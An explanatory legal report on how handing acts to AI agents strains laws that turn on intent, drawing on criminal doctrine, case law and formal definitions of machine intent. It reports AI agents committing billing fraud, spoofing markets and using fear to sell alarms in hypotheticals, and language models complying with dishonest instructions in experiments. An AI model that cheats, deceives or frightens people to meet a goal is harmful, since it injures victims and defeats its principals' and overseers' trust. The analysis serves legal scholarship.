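# How Delegating Acts to AI Agents Affects Laws That Depend on Intent or Purpose

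## How intent and purpose decide which rules apply to an act

Many legal rules apply to an act because of what the actor intended or what the act was for. A soldier who shoots an enemy fighter acts under the law of armed conflict. A police officer who shoots a bank robber acts under the law on policing, which permits far less, even if both fire the same rifle from the same distance. A large order on a stock exchange can be ordinary trading or unlawful manipulation, and the only difference may be why the trader placed it. A legal regime is a body of rules that governs a class of acts. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that an offence requires.

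Legislators and judges made these rules for people and for companies that act through people. People now delegate many acts to AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal with little or no human direction of each step. An agent can place an order or send a message that nobody at the company has in mind. Which rules apply then depends on legal distinctions that are much older than AI.

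### One message and five states of mind

Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms sends a householder a false message: "Burglars will be on your street tonight, and they will hurt anyone they find at home." The householder sits up all night, terrified.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, defines four levels of fault. It also leaves room for offences that need no fault at all. Applied to the message, they look like this:

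- **Purpose.** The sales manager wants to frighten the householder, because frightened people buy alarms. Causing fear is the manager's "conscious object". "Intentionally" means the same thing in the Code. Where an offence demands purpose about one particular result, such as an artificial price, this report uses the term specific intent.
- **Knowledge.** The manager would rather sell alarms to calm people, but is aware that this message is practically certain to frighten them.
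- **Recklessness.** The manager sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk of terrifying someone and sends the message anyway. Ignoring the risk has to be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence.** The risk never crosses the manager's mind. It should have, and a reasonable person would not have missed it so badly.
- **Strict liability.** The manager's state of mind makes no difference to whether the company is liable.

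Strict liability can apply if the company delivers the message as a phone call in a synthetic voice without the householder's consent. In the United States, that call can breach the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The Act imposes strict liability and allows no defence of honest error, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *Impact of ACA International, Other New TCPA Circuit Court Rulings*. Each unwanted call can cost the caller $500, or $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly, so the caller's state of mind still affects the amount.

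The Code ranks its four levels of fault, so proof of purpose is enough for an offence that requires recklessness, but proof of recklessness does not establish purpose. Where a statute does not specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness. An act done without purpose can therefore still be a crime if there is an offence that requires a lower level of fault. To cover people who avoid finding out, the Code also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

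Two British offences show how much can turn on the rung. Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the offence of false communication requires that the sender knew the information was false and intended to cause "non-trivial" harm. The offence of threatening communication covers threats of death or serious harm, and there recklessness about the recipient's fear is enough. A manager who never checked whether the burglar story was true is probably safe from the first charge but not necessarily from the second. (A court would still have to decide whether the words are a threat or just a warning. The Act does cover fear of violence by someone other than the sender.)

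These rules are less clear in court than on paper. Crump (2010), in *What Does Intent Mean?*, points out that "intent" has many legal meanings and that outcomes often depend on which one a court picks. Courts also can't observe intent directly, so unless the actor confesses, they must infer it from circumstantial evidence.

### Sorting the act and blaming the actor

So far, the manager's state of mind has determined whether someone is liable under a given rule. It can also determine, before any question of liability, what kind of act this is and therefore which body of rules governs it.

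The same message may be terrorism if a man sends it to every household of a religious minority in one town because he believes that they do not belong there and wants them gone. In UK law, the sender must normally threaten serious violence or certain other grave harms, and must design the threat to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public. He must also make it "for the purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause". The alarm company could terrify the same households with the same words without meeting that last condition, because it wanted only sales.

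In *'Cause' in the Terrorism Act 2000* (2025), Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and the philosopher Quassim Cassam explain what the Act's cause condition is for. They argue that a cause must go beyond the merely personal, rest on ideals or values, and be something other people could adopt. Terrorist violence is a special case because others may come to share the cause and repeat the violence. Gangland violence can be just as horrible, but it has a much narrower set of perpetrators and targets. On this view, purpose identifies a distinct kind of danger, not how wicked the sender is.

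The two jobs can be separate even within one case. In *Borden v. United States* (2021, text on FindLaw), Charles Borden had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but federal law set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Supreme Court held that one of Borden's earlier convictions, for reckless aggravated assault in Tennessee, did not count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the justices, reasoned that force "against the person of another" has to be aimed at someone. The American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) reports that she cited the Code's definitions. Her reading covers a driver who steers at a neighbour he hates and a getaway driver who would prefer a clear road but hits a pedestrian he can see, but not a driver who is merely reckless.

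Recklessness was therefore enough to convict Borden of the assault, but not enough to put that assault in the category that triggers the longer sentence. This distinction is important for delegation. If the required state of mind is missing at the liability stage, the defendant wins under rules that still apply, while if it is missing at the sorting stage, different rules apply to the act, and these may be looser or stricter.

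### Purpose in the mind and purpose in the act

So far, "purpose" has meant a person's state of mind, which lawyers call subjective intent. Some rules instead use the word to mean an act's objective purpose, which an observer can infer from the act itself.

The law of armed conflict has a well-developed rule that depends on an act's purpose. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and one condition for this is a belligerent nexus, meaning the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says this purpose lies in the design of the act or operation and does not depend on every participant's mindset. A civilian who fights under duress can therefore still lose protection. A shoot-out between police and hostage-takers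 in an ordinary bank robbery lacks the nexus even during a war, so the rules of law enforcement govern it. The reason for not relying on mindset is practical, as the experts the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that a soldier cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives in a split second.

Similarly, the US federal definition of international terrorism (govinfo) covers certain dangerous crimes that "appear to be intended" to intimidate a civilian population or influence a government. Contract law goes further. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a court was prepared to enforce an offer made as a joke because the other side could reasonably take it seriously. Rane groups this case with a recent ruling in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information its chatbot had invented. Nobody had to establish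 what the chatbot or the airline had meant.

Objective tests may also be hard to apply to AI agents, even though they do not depend on anyone's state of mind. The ICRC makes an exception for a driver who does not know that there is a remote-controlled bomb in the vehicle. In the ICRC's view, the driver is not really performing an action and keeps civilian protection, while the operation as a whole keeps its belligerent nexus because somebody else designed it. An objective test can ignore what the driver was thinking, but "designed to" still seems to require a designer, and it is much less obvious who that is when an AI agent drew up the plan.

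Subjective and objective tests also differ less in evidence than in theory, because outward conduct matters under both. Hall and Cassam accept that a court can infer a person's cause from words and behaviour, and that a manifesto or a link to an existing group is strong evidence. Under a subjective test, conduct is only evidence of the person's cause, which the person can rebut, whereas an objective test requires proof of what a reasonable observer would make of the conduct.

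### How much the principal hands over

The person, company or state on whose behalf an AI agent acts is its principal. The term comes from the law of agency, but using it here does not imply that the law of agency applies. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, searches for hotels within the budget and buys the flights. The traveller intended to go on holiday, but it is less clear whether they intended to stay at that particular hotel. For a holiday, this rarely matters.

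It matters more for the alarm company, and how much depends on what the manager actually handed over.

A manager delegates least by writing the burglar message and explicitly ordering the agent to send it to 500 numbers. This changes very little in law. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three models by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. In the first, which fits this case, the AI system is an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack, and the person who gave the order is the perpetrator. The *Online Safety Act 2023* has much the same effect, because a person who "causes" a communication to be sent counts as sending it.

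More often the manager will set a goal, such as selling 200 alarms in this district by Friday, and leave the means open. The agent produces the burglar message because frightening messages have brought in more orders. The manager's purpose was to make sales, and frightening people was the agent's means of achieving it.

Fear can also be a foreseeable side effect of something the manager approved. If the instruction was to send every household a nightly alert about local crime, fear would not advance the task, but anyone who thought about it briefly would expect the alerts to terrify some people. Hallevy's second model covers users and programmers who knew that an offence was a natural and probable consequence of using their system. The manager's place on the ladder depends on how much of this fear they foresaw.

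Finally, the agent may do something nobody foresaw. The manager asks it to find out which phone numbers on an old customer list still work, and it sends everyone the burglar message because frightened people reply.

The line between a foreseeable side effect and an unforeseen act is blurry, and arguably gets blurrier as agents become more capable. A draft legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, outlined in CMS's *UKJT consultation*, defines AI as technology that is autonomous, a term meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output. If AI is unpredictable by definition, a company may never be able to call a bad output unforeseeable. The Law Commission raises this worry for the law of negligence, where even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism does not have to be. But foreseeability is only one element of negligence, and a company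 that took all reasonable precautions may still not be liable. Foreseeability also does not establish purpose, knowledge or recklessness, which depend on what a person actually had in mind.

### How delegation can disturb a classification

When an AI agent carries out an act, there may be no human who held the required state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the messages, so it may be hard to show that the company knew of any lie. Courts have already faced a simpler version of this problem. Kingston describes a British teenager who successfully defended a hacking charge by arguing that a malicious program had launched the attack from the teenager's computer.

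In other cases a human did make a relevant decision, but that decision is too remote from the act. For example, a household robot might injure a child after passing a huge number of safety tests, and its maker might argue that the robot's behaviour was an intervening cause or was unforeseeable.

The third way is that the definition may assume a human actor, regardless of anyone's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* defines an "act" as a "bodily movement" and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI agent that sends a message has no body to move and is not a person under this definition.

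If an act lacks the purpose that one set of rules requires, a different set may apply. For example, if a sentry gun on a disputed border fires at people crossing at night, and the shooting turns out to have no belligerent nexus (a connection to the armed conflict), the rules on policing govern it rather than the laxer rules of combat.

In some cases, no regime may apply. The Law Commission gives the example of two competitors' agents that collude on price without either company's knowledge, which could leave no agreement between the companies for competition law to prohibit. Similarly, an agent's manipulative trades may not be an offence where the law requires an intent that no trader had. The Law Commission calls cases in which nobody is liable "liability gaps", but notes that they may not materialise and that plenty of harm that humans do to each other also leads to no liability.

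Delegating an act to an AI system can also bring it under stricter rules. A salesperson who rings a householder and talks about burglars is outside the US rules on artificial voices. If the company gives the call to an AI system with a synthetic voice, those rules apply, including the strict liability described above. The FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". A telemarketer using such a voice therefore needs the householder's prior written consent unless an exemption applies. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that this holds even when a live person on the call is controlling the voice.

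## The argument that delegation leaves an act with no one who intended it

When an AI agent sends investors false statements that no employee has read, the company has an obvious defence, which is that nobody there lied. The same defence is available wherever a rule depends on a state of mind. In general form it goes like this:

1. The rule applies only if someone had a particular state of mind about the act, such as knowledge that a statement was false.
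2. The AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognises.
3. The principal did not have the required state of mind about this act.
4. No legal doctrine supplies the missing state of mind, for example by treating an employee's knowledge as the company's.
5. Therefore the rule does not apply to the act.

The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that premise 3 covers every human who might have intended the act, including whoever built or configured the agent. Otherwise, the premises could all be true even though an engineer intended the act.

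Premise 1 is false for much of the law. Negligence, for instance, requires no intent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final legal statement on AI, published in July 2026, concluded that English private law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But the statement covers only "non-deliberate" harm, as the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains, so it does not help a prosecutor who has to prove fraud. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, traces part of the worry to the habit of describing AI systems as if they were people. For Kim, the main difficulty in tort law is that so many people are involved in the link between human conduct and harm.

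Some scholars reject premise 2 because they think an AI agent can have functional intent, which is defined by how a system selects its actions. Even if they are wrong, the argument also depends on premises 3 and 4, which both have weaknesses.

### How the argument developed

The early version of this argument was about opacity. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) pointed out that courts can sometimes use a program's instructions to infer what its programmer wanted, though this is often difficult. Intent was hard to prove even with the first high-speed trading programs, which mostly followed hand-written rules. Early lawsuits against the firms behind them largely failed, some at the outset because the claimants had not adequately alleged intent. The first criminal conviction for spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel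 them before anyone can accept) relied on testimony from the programmer, who said the trader had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy".

Machine-learning systems don't follow hand-written rules. Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if nobody can work out, even afterwards, how it reached a decision or which inputs mattered most. With a weak black box, investigators can probe the system and roughly rank the inputs by importance.

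Bathaee's main example is a neural network meant to find a profitable way to trade shares. It has price data, news feeds and a Twitter account, and within months it makes steady profits. It places many orders and withdraws some of them, and it retweets news stories before and after its trades. Then a share price crashes, the system makes money on the crash, and investors sue, alleging phantom orders and false retweets. The designer replies that the only goal was profit. Bathaee writes that "there will almost never be any liability" where liability depends on whether the creator intended the effect.

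This argument confuses whether the designer intended manipulation with whether that intent can be proved. A designer who never thought about manipulation didn't intend it, however transparent the network is, but one who hoped for it did, and an email or a colleague's testimony could prove that even if the network is opaque. Opacity only prevents people from inferring the designer's purpose from the program's design. The designer in the example can still see the withdrawn orders and the retweets, and will find it harder to plead ignorance the longer they go on.

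In Bathaee's second kind of case, a human has a state of mind, but an innocent one. A bank uses an AI system to value thousands of homes and presents the valuations to investors as its opinion. Under US securities law, a wrong opinion is generally not a false statement if the speaker sincerely held it, and the bank can truthfully say that it trusted its system. The investors could still argue that the bank left out something important about how it formed the opinion, but that is hard to show if nobody can tell whether the system gave the homes' floor area any weight. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability for autonomous systems, based on how transparent the system is, what limits its users set and how closely they watched it.

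By 2025 the emphasis had moved from the opacity of AI systems to their autonomy. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives two hypothetical cases. (Scienter is the culpable state of mind that US fraud law requires.) In one, a struggling hospital has an AI agent bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months the agent starts using inaccurate billing codes that inflate the payments. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". In the other case, a small trading firm's agent engages in widespread spoofing because its training material included a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned the practice.

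Peterson and Nolette conclude that no human in either case acted knowingly or willfully. At worst, people were negligent in not catching the errors, which is not enough for these crimes. They expect this gap in criminal liability to close eventually, as jurors learn what responsible use of an AI agent looks like. In the meantime, prosecutors may turn to civil claims. For those claims, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would apply objective standards to AI agents and their users, and California's AB 316 now rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

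The conclusion "at worst negligent" follows from how Peterson and Nolette built the examples. Nobody at the hospital suspects anything. If the billing director noticed that the average bill had gone up by a third, with the same patients and the same treatments, and decided not to look into it, that would be a good deal worse than negligence. In the trading example, Peterson and Nolette write that the agent itself "knowingly" violated the ban, putting the word in quotation marks, but then say that AI does not have intent in the way individuals do. If they mean "knowingly" literally, premise 2 is false, at least for knowledge. The outdated statute book would not give a human trader a defense either, since by their own account "knowingly" refers to the facts and not to the law.

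The Law Commission's investor example falls under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which covers reckless false statements as well as knowing ones. Recklessness is a lower threshold than knowledge, but the Commission thinks it may also be difficult to establish. The company knew that the system was making statements but did not know about any particular one, and the risk of a false statement may have looked small after careful development and testing.

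This seems generous to the company, because a person can be aware of a risk without knowing about the particular false statement that results. The same discussion paper says that AI models "routinely" produce false information, often in a highly credible form. A company that lets a model write to investors unchecked will struggle to persuade a court that the risk never occurred to anyone. The main dispute would probably be about whether it was reasonable to take the risk, and the testing is relevant to that. A prosecutor would also need to find a person whose awareness the court can attribute to the company.

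A more recent version of the worry concerns chains of agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a person who gives a task to an agent, which divides it among thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. That makes evidence harder to collect, but a human still gave the first instruction, and the number of subagents does not change what that person had in mind.

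### Four doctrines that could supply the missing state of mind

Premise 4 is risky because it is a claim about all legal doctrine. Courts have dealt with people who act through others for centuries, and at least four doctrines could apply.

Innocent agency is the oldest of these doctrines. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though she had not planned for the child to give the poison. The doctrine attributes only the child's act to the mother, so she must have the intention herself, as she did here. A court may not need the doctrine for an AI agent, because a person who uses a tool to commit a crime has committed it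 directly.

An employer's liability for employees works differently, because the employer can be held liable for an employee's whole wrong. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, even if the first is not personally at fault. US courts extend the idea to corporate crime, so a company can be guilty because an employee committed an offence on its behalf and within the scope of the job. But someone must still have committed the wrong, and an AI system has no legal personality, so no court can treat it as the guilty employee. Prosecutors also can't easily use the doctrine against individual managers. Peterson and Nolette cite US decisions under which due process generally requires some personal blameworthiness before a court can imprison anyone.

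Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who strongly suspects that an agent is sending lies, and turns off the message log to avoid seeing them, would seem to meet both conditions. But a manager probably meets neither if they don't read the log because it grows by 40,000 messages a day.

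The last doctrine, corporate knowledge, lets a court combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat the employees' combined knowledge as the bank's. At the alarm company, one employee might know that householders are complaining about burglar messages, while another knows that the agent writes its own texts. Together they know that the company's agent is frightening people. But it is much less clear that a company knows what is in a log that no human has read. Intent is also harder to combine this way than knowledge. Peterson and Nolette quote a ruling against the tobacco company Philip Morris, under which corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful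 intent of specific employees.

### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil case decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is perhaps the best test of premises 3 and 4 so far. It concerned contracts that two programs made without any human knowing of them at the time.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that ran with minimal human intervention and took its prices from the exchange's order book. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the order book was ever empty. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update its own market-making program, which made about 98% of the market-making trades, and the order book thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and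 automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Because no human was involved in the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade through programs. It looked instead at what Boonen knew between writing the program and the moment of the trades. It found that he did not know that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and that he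 was not trying to profit from such a mistake. He had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what Boonen would have believed if he had known the circumstances, and he thought the answer was plain. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

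The majority's reasoning counts against premise 3, even though B2C2 won. Commentators had objected that nobody can program a computer with knowledge of a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The judges replied that it is enough that the programmer foresaw that a mistake of that type might occur and designed the program to exploit it. If criminal courts reasoned the same way, a manager who set up an agent to exploit frightened householders could not escape liability by proving that he never saw the burglar message. How much the words "about this act" protect a principal depends on how specifically a court describes the act.

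The approach is harder to use when nobody chose the output. The Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input and do only what someone programmed them to do. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state is relevant in that situation.

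Determinism is arguably the wrong test, though. In principle, an engineer can set up a language model so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, and still no human decided what the answer would be. Boonen was linked to the trades because he had chosen the price himself.

### Where each doctrine runs out

The table applies the four doctrines, and the programmer approach from *Quoine*, to the alarm company's four ways of delegating. It covers two offences, one that requires the sender to have known that a message would frighten people and one that requires the sender to have aimed to frighten them.

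| | Manager orders the burglar message | Manager sets a sales goal and leaves the means open | Manager approves nightly crime alerts | Agent sends a message that nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | Enough for both offences | Enough only if the manager wanted fear or knew it would follow | Enough for knowledge if the manager was practically certain of the fear | Fails |
| Employer liability | Extends the manager's guilt to the company | Works only if some employee had the state of mind | Extends the manager's knowledge to the company | Fails, as no employee committed an offence |
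| Wilful blindness | Unnecessary | Supplies knowledge if the manager suspected scare tactics and avoided checking | Supplies knowledge if the manager suspected the effect and avoided the complaints | Fails until someone suspects |
| Corporate knowledge | Unnecessary | Supplies knowledge if employees had all the pieces between them | Supplies knowledge once employees hear of the effect | Fails until reports reach employees |
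| Programmer's knowledge | Points to the manager, who chose the words | Works if someone designed the agent to exploit fear | Works if whoever set up the alerts knew their effect | Fails |

None of the doctrines can create a purpose that no human had. They can supply knowledge, or carry one person's purpose over to a company, so the argument is strongest against offences that require specific intent. (The gap is narrower in England, where a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant foresaw it as virtually certain.)

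A case can also move out of the last column over time. An agent that works for weeks will usually repeat itself, and a burglar message that surprised everyone the first time may no longer be a surprise by the five-hundredth. In *Quoine*, the judges would have taken into account anything Boonen learned before the trades went through. If a company hears about the messages and leaves the agent running, its case belongs in one of the other columns.

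The remaining case, the sales goal, is the hardest. The manager gave no order to frighten anyone, so the argument's success depends on whether the manager lacked that purpose or had it but didn't say so.

### People who avoid giving the order

Experiments provide evidence that people use vague instructions to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, participants see a die roll and report the result, earning more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the number themselves, 95% were honest.

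Other participants delegated the report to a machine. Some wrote rules specifying which number the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% of them were honest. Some trained the machine on examples they chose from an earlier player who had been honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest, and about half of them were honest. The rest only set a goal, on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and just 12% to 16% of them were honest. Between a third and a half of the cheaters in this group cheated as much as they could.

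Participants who turned the dial towards profit did not have to write an instruction to lie. But most could presumably work out that the only way to make more money from a die roll is to report a number that did not come up. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for many of them. They had the dishonest purpose, or at least the knowledge, and the dial let them act on it without stating it. Köbis commented that people are more willing to cheat through machines, "especially when they don't have to say it outright".

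The studies measured how participants behaved, not whether a judge or jury would infer a guilty purpose from a dial setting. They also describe groups, and the fact that most people in an experiment cheated does not prove beyond reasonable doubt what one sales manager was thinking. And the manager has a better excuse than the participants did, because an agent can sell 200 alarms honestly. A prosecutor would want further evidence, for example that the manager knew how earlier sales were made.

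In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words, and both people and language models acted on them. The tasks were the die roll and a game in which players could under-report their income to avoid tax. People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions were fully dishonest, people complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. All of these models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

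These results matter for proof as well as prevention. A human employee who is asked to cheat may refuse and become a witness. An AI agent that complies removes that obstacle, but the boss's typed request is among the strongest evidence of purpose. A boss who understands this has a reason to give the agent a goal instead of asking it to cheat.

The researchers also tested safeguards against dishonest instructions. These often failed, and the most effective was a line in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. The hospital in Peterson and Nolette's example had only a general instruction not to break the law. If general instructions are just as weak when the goal is lawful, a prosecutor could argue that a hospital that knew this and never explicitly forbade false billing codes consciously disregarded the risk of fraud. But this argument would establish only recklessness,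 and the health care fraud statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and willfully.

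## Whether an AI agent can have intent in the law's sense

Delegating an act to an AI agent can leave the act with no one who intended it only if the agent has no state of mind that the law recognises. Whether an agent has one depends partly on what "intent" means, which judges have been reluctant to define. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case from the 1980s, Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on the word and to leave it to "the jury's good sense". That doesn't help an engineer who wants to check whether an agent intends something criminal before deploying it. Several researchers have therefore written definitions that a machine could in principle satisfy.

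### Aims and side effects

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws mainly on English criminal law to define direct intent. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause it, and aims at it. The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the death if he hits. An agent also intends the steps necessary to achieve its aim. In 1960 an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

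Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent foresees as virtually certain. Ashton adapts a standard example, in which a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance and has no wish to kill anyone. If the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers' chance of dying is also about one in ten, which is far from certain. But their deaths are almost certain if the plane explodes as he plans, and Ashton treats that as enough for oblique intent. The side effect must be almost certain, by the agent's own estimate, to follow either from the action or from the result it aims at.

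The weak point is the word "aims", because Ashton lets an aim be implied whenever the agent had an alternative that it foresaw as less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this means a commuter who drives to work and runs over a pedestrian intended to do so, since driving carries a small foreseeable risk of killing someone and the train carries a smaller one. Ashton defends the clause with the example of firing a loaded gun at someone's head. But a court infers the aim there because no innocent explanation is plausible, and the fact that the shooter could have chosen not to fire adds very little.

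### Would the agent have acted differently?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to separate aims from side effects. It bases its definition of intent on what the agent would have done if the outcome had been certain whatever it did. Alice, for example, intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

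The central condition of the formal definition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\right]$$

Here π is the policy the agent follows (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ is an alternative it could have followed, and U is whatever it tries to maximise. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which those outcomes are held fixed. The left side is the value of U the agent expects from following π. The right side is the value it would expect from following π̂ if the outcomes in Y turned out just as they would have under π. The agent intends those outcomes if the inequality holds for some alternative policy and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy it. Both sides use the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

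Suppose a trading agent that tries to maximise cash has 10,000 shares to sell at $20.00. It can place a plain sell order and receive $200,000. Or it can first place a large buy order that it will withdraw, which pushes the price up to $20.10 and costs $300 in fees. The sale then brings in $201,000, or $200,700 after fees, so the agent places the buy order first. A pension fund buys the shares and pays $1,000 more than it would have.

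| What is certain to happen anyway | Payoff from the plain sale | Payoff from the large order | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $200,700 | |
| The price is $20.10 | $201,000 | $200,700 | Yes |
| The pension fund loses $1,000 | $200,000 | $200,700 | No |

The agent intended to move the price, because if the higher price were certain anyway, the plain sale would be at least as good as the large order. If only the fund's loss were certain, the large order would still be better than the plain sale. If both were certain, the plain sale would again be at least as good, but the price alone is enough for that result, so the loss is not part of what the agent intended.

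Now suppose a different agent places the same buy order because a client wants a large stake in the company. The price again rises by ten cents, but this time the rise only makes the purchase more expensive. If the price were certain to rise whatever the agent did, no alternative to the order would become more attractive, so the agent did not intend the rise. The definition can therefore distinguish two agents whose orders look identical to everyone else in the market.

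However, the definition from Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent. The pension fund's loss was a virtually certain side effect, so the first agent obliquely intended it under Ashton's definition but didn't intend it at all under theirs. A prosecutor charging an offence that requires only knowledge would want to use Ashton's definition.

Investigators will rarely know what an agent is maximising, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. Investigators make the outcome certain, run the agent again and check whether it behaves differently. For the trading agent, they would run a simulation that holds the price at $20.10 whatever the agent does. If the agent stops placing the large order, it was placing the order to move the price. The behavioural and formal tests give the same result for an agent that always chooses optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by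 doing so.

The test's results are harder to interpret for language models. The researchers told GPT-4, by now an old model, to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word but carried on if the user said "apple", which is what the test predicts for an agent that intends "banana". In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. The researchers suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Editing a prompt to make one outcome certain can also change other things that affect the model's response.

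### Legal status and legal attribution

These definitions describe functional intent, which is intent defined by how a system selects its actions. They don't establish that courts should give it legal weight. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that courts should. They separate status, meaning whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties, from attribution, meaning whether the law should treat its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and hold a human or company responsible. A company has no mind, but courts convict companies of crimes that require intent. US statutes on electronic contracts bind people to deals their software made, even if no one was monitoring it. On this view, an AI agent can have intent for a legal purpose without being a legal person.

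In one of Gervais and Nay's experiments, an agent had to build a small web server while they sabotaged its environment with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it succeeded most often under the worst conditions, when it had to abandon its tools and try something new. Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose.

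But it is evidence of purpose about the server, which a human had asked for. Legal disputes will usually be about something nobody asked for, such as the fear that the alarm company's agent causes while selling alarms. An agent that pursues its sales goal for weeks may be frightening people as a means to that goal or as a side effect, and persistence alone doesn't show which. Its changes of method are more informative. If the agent drops every message that doesn't frighten people, even the otherwise persuasive ones, it appears to be using fear as a means.

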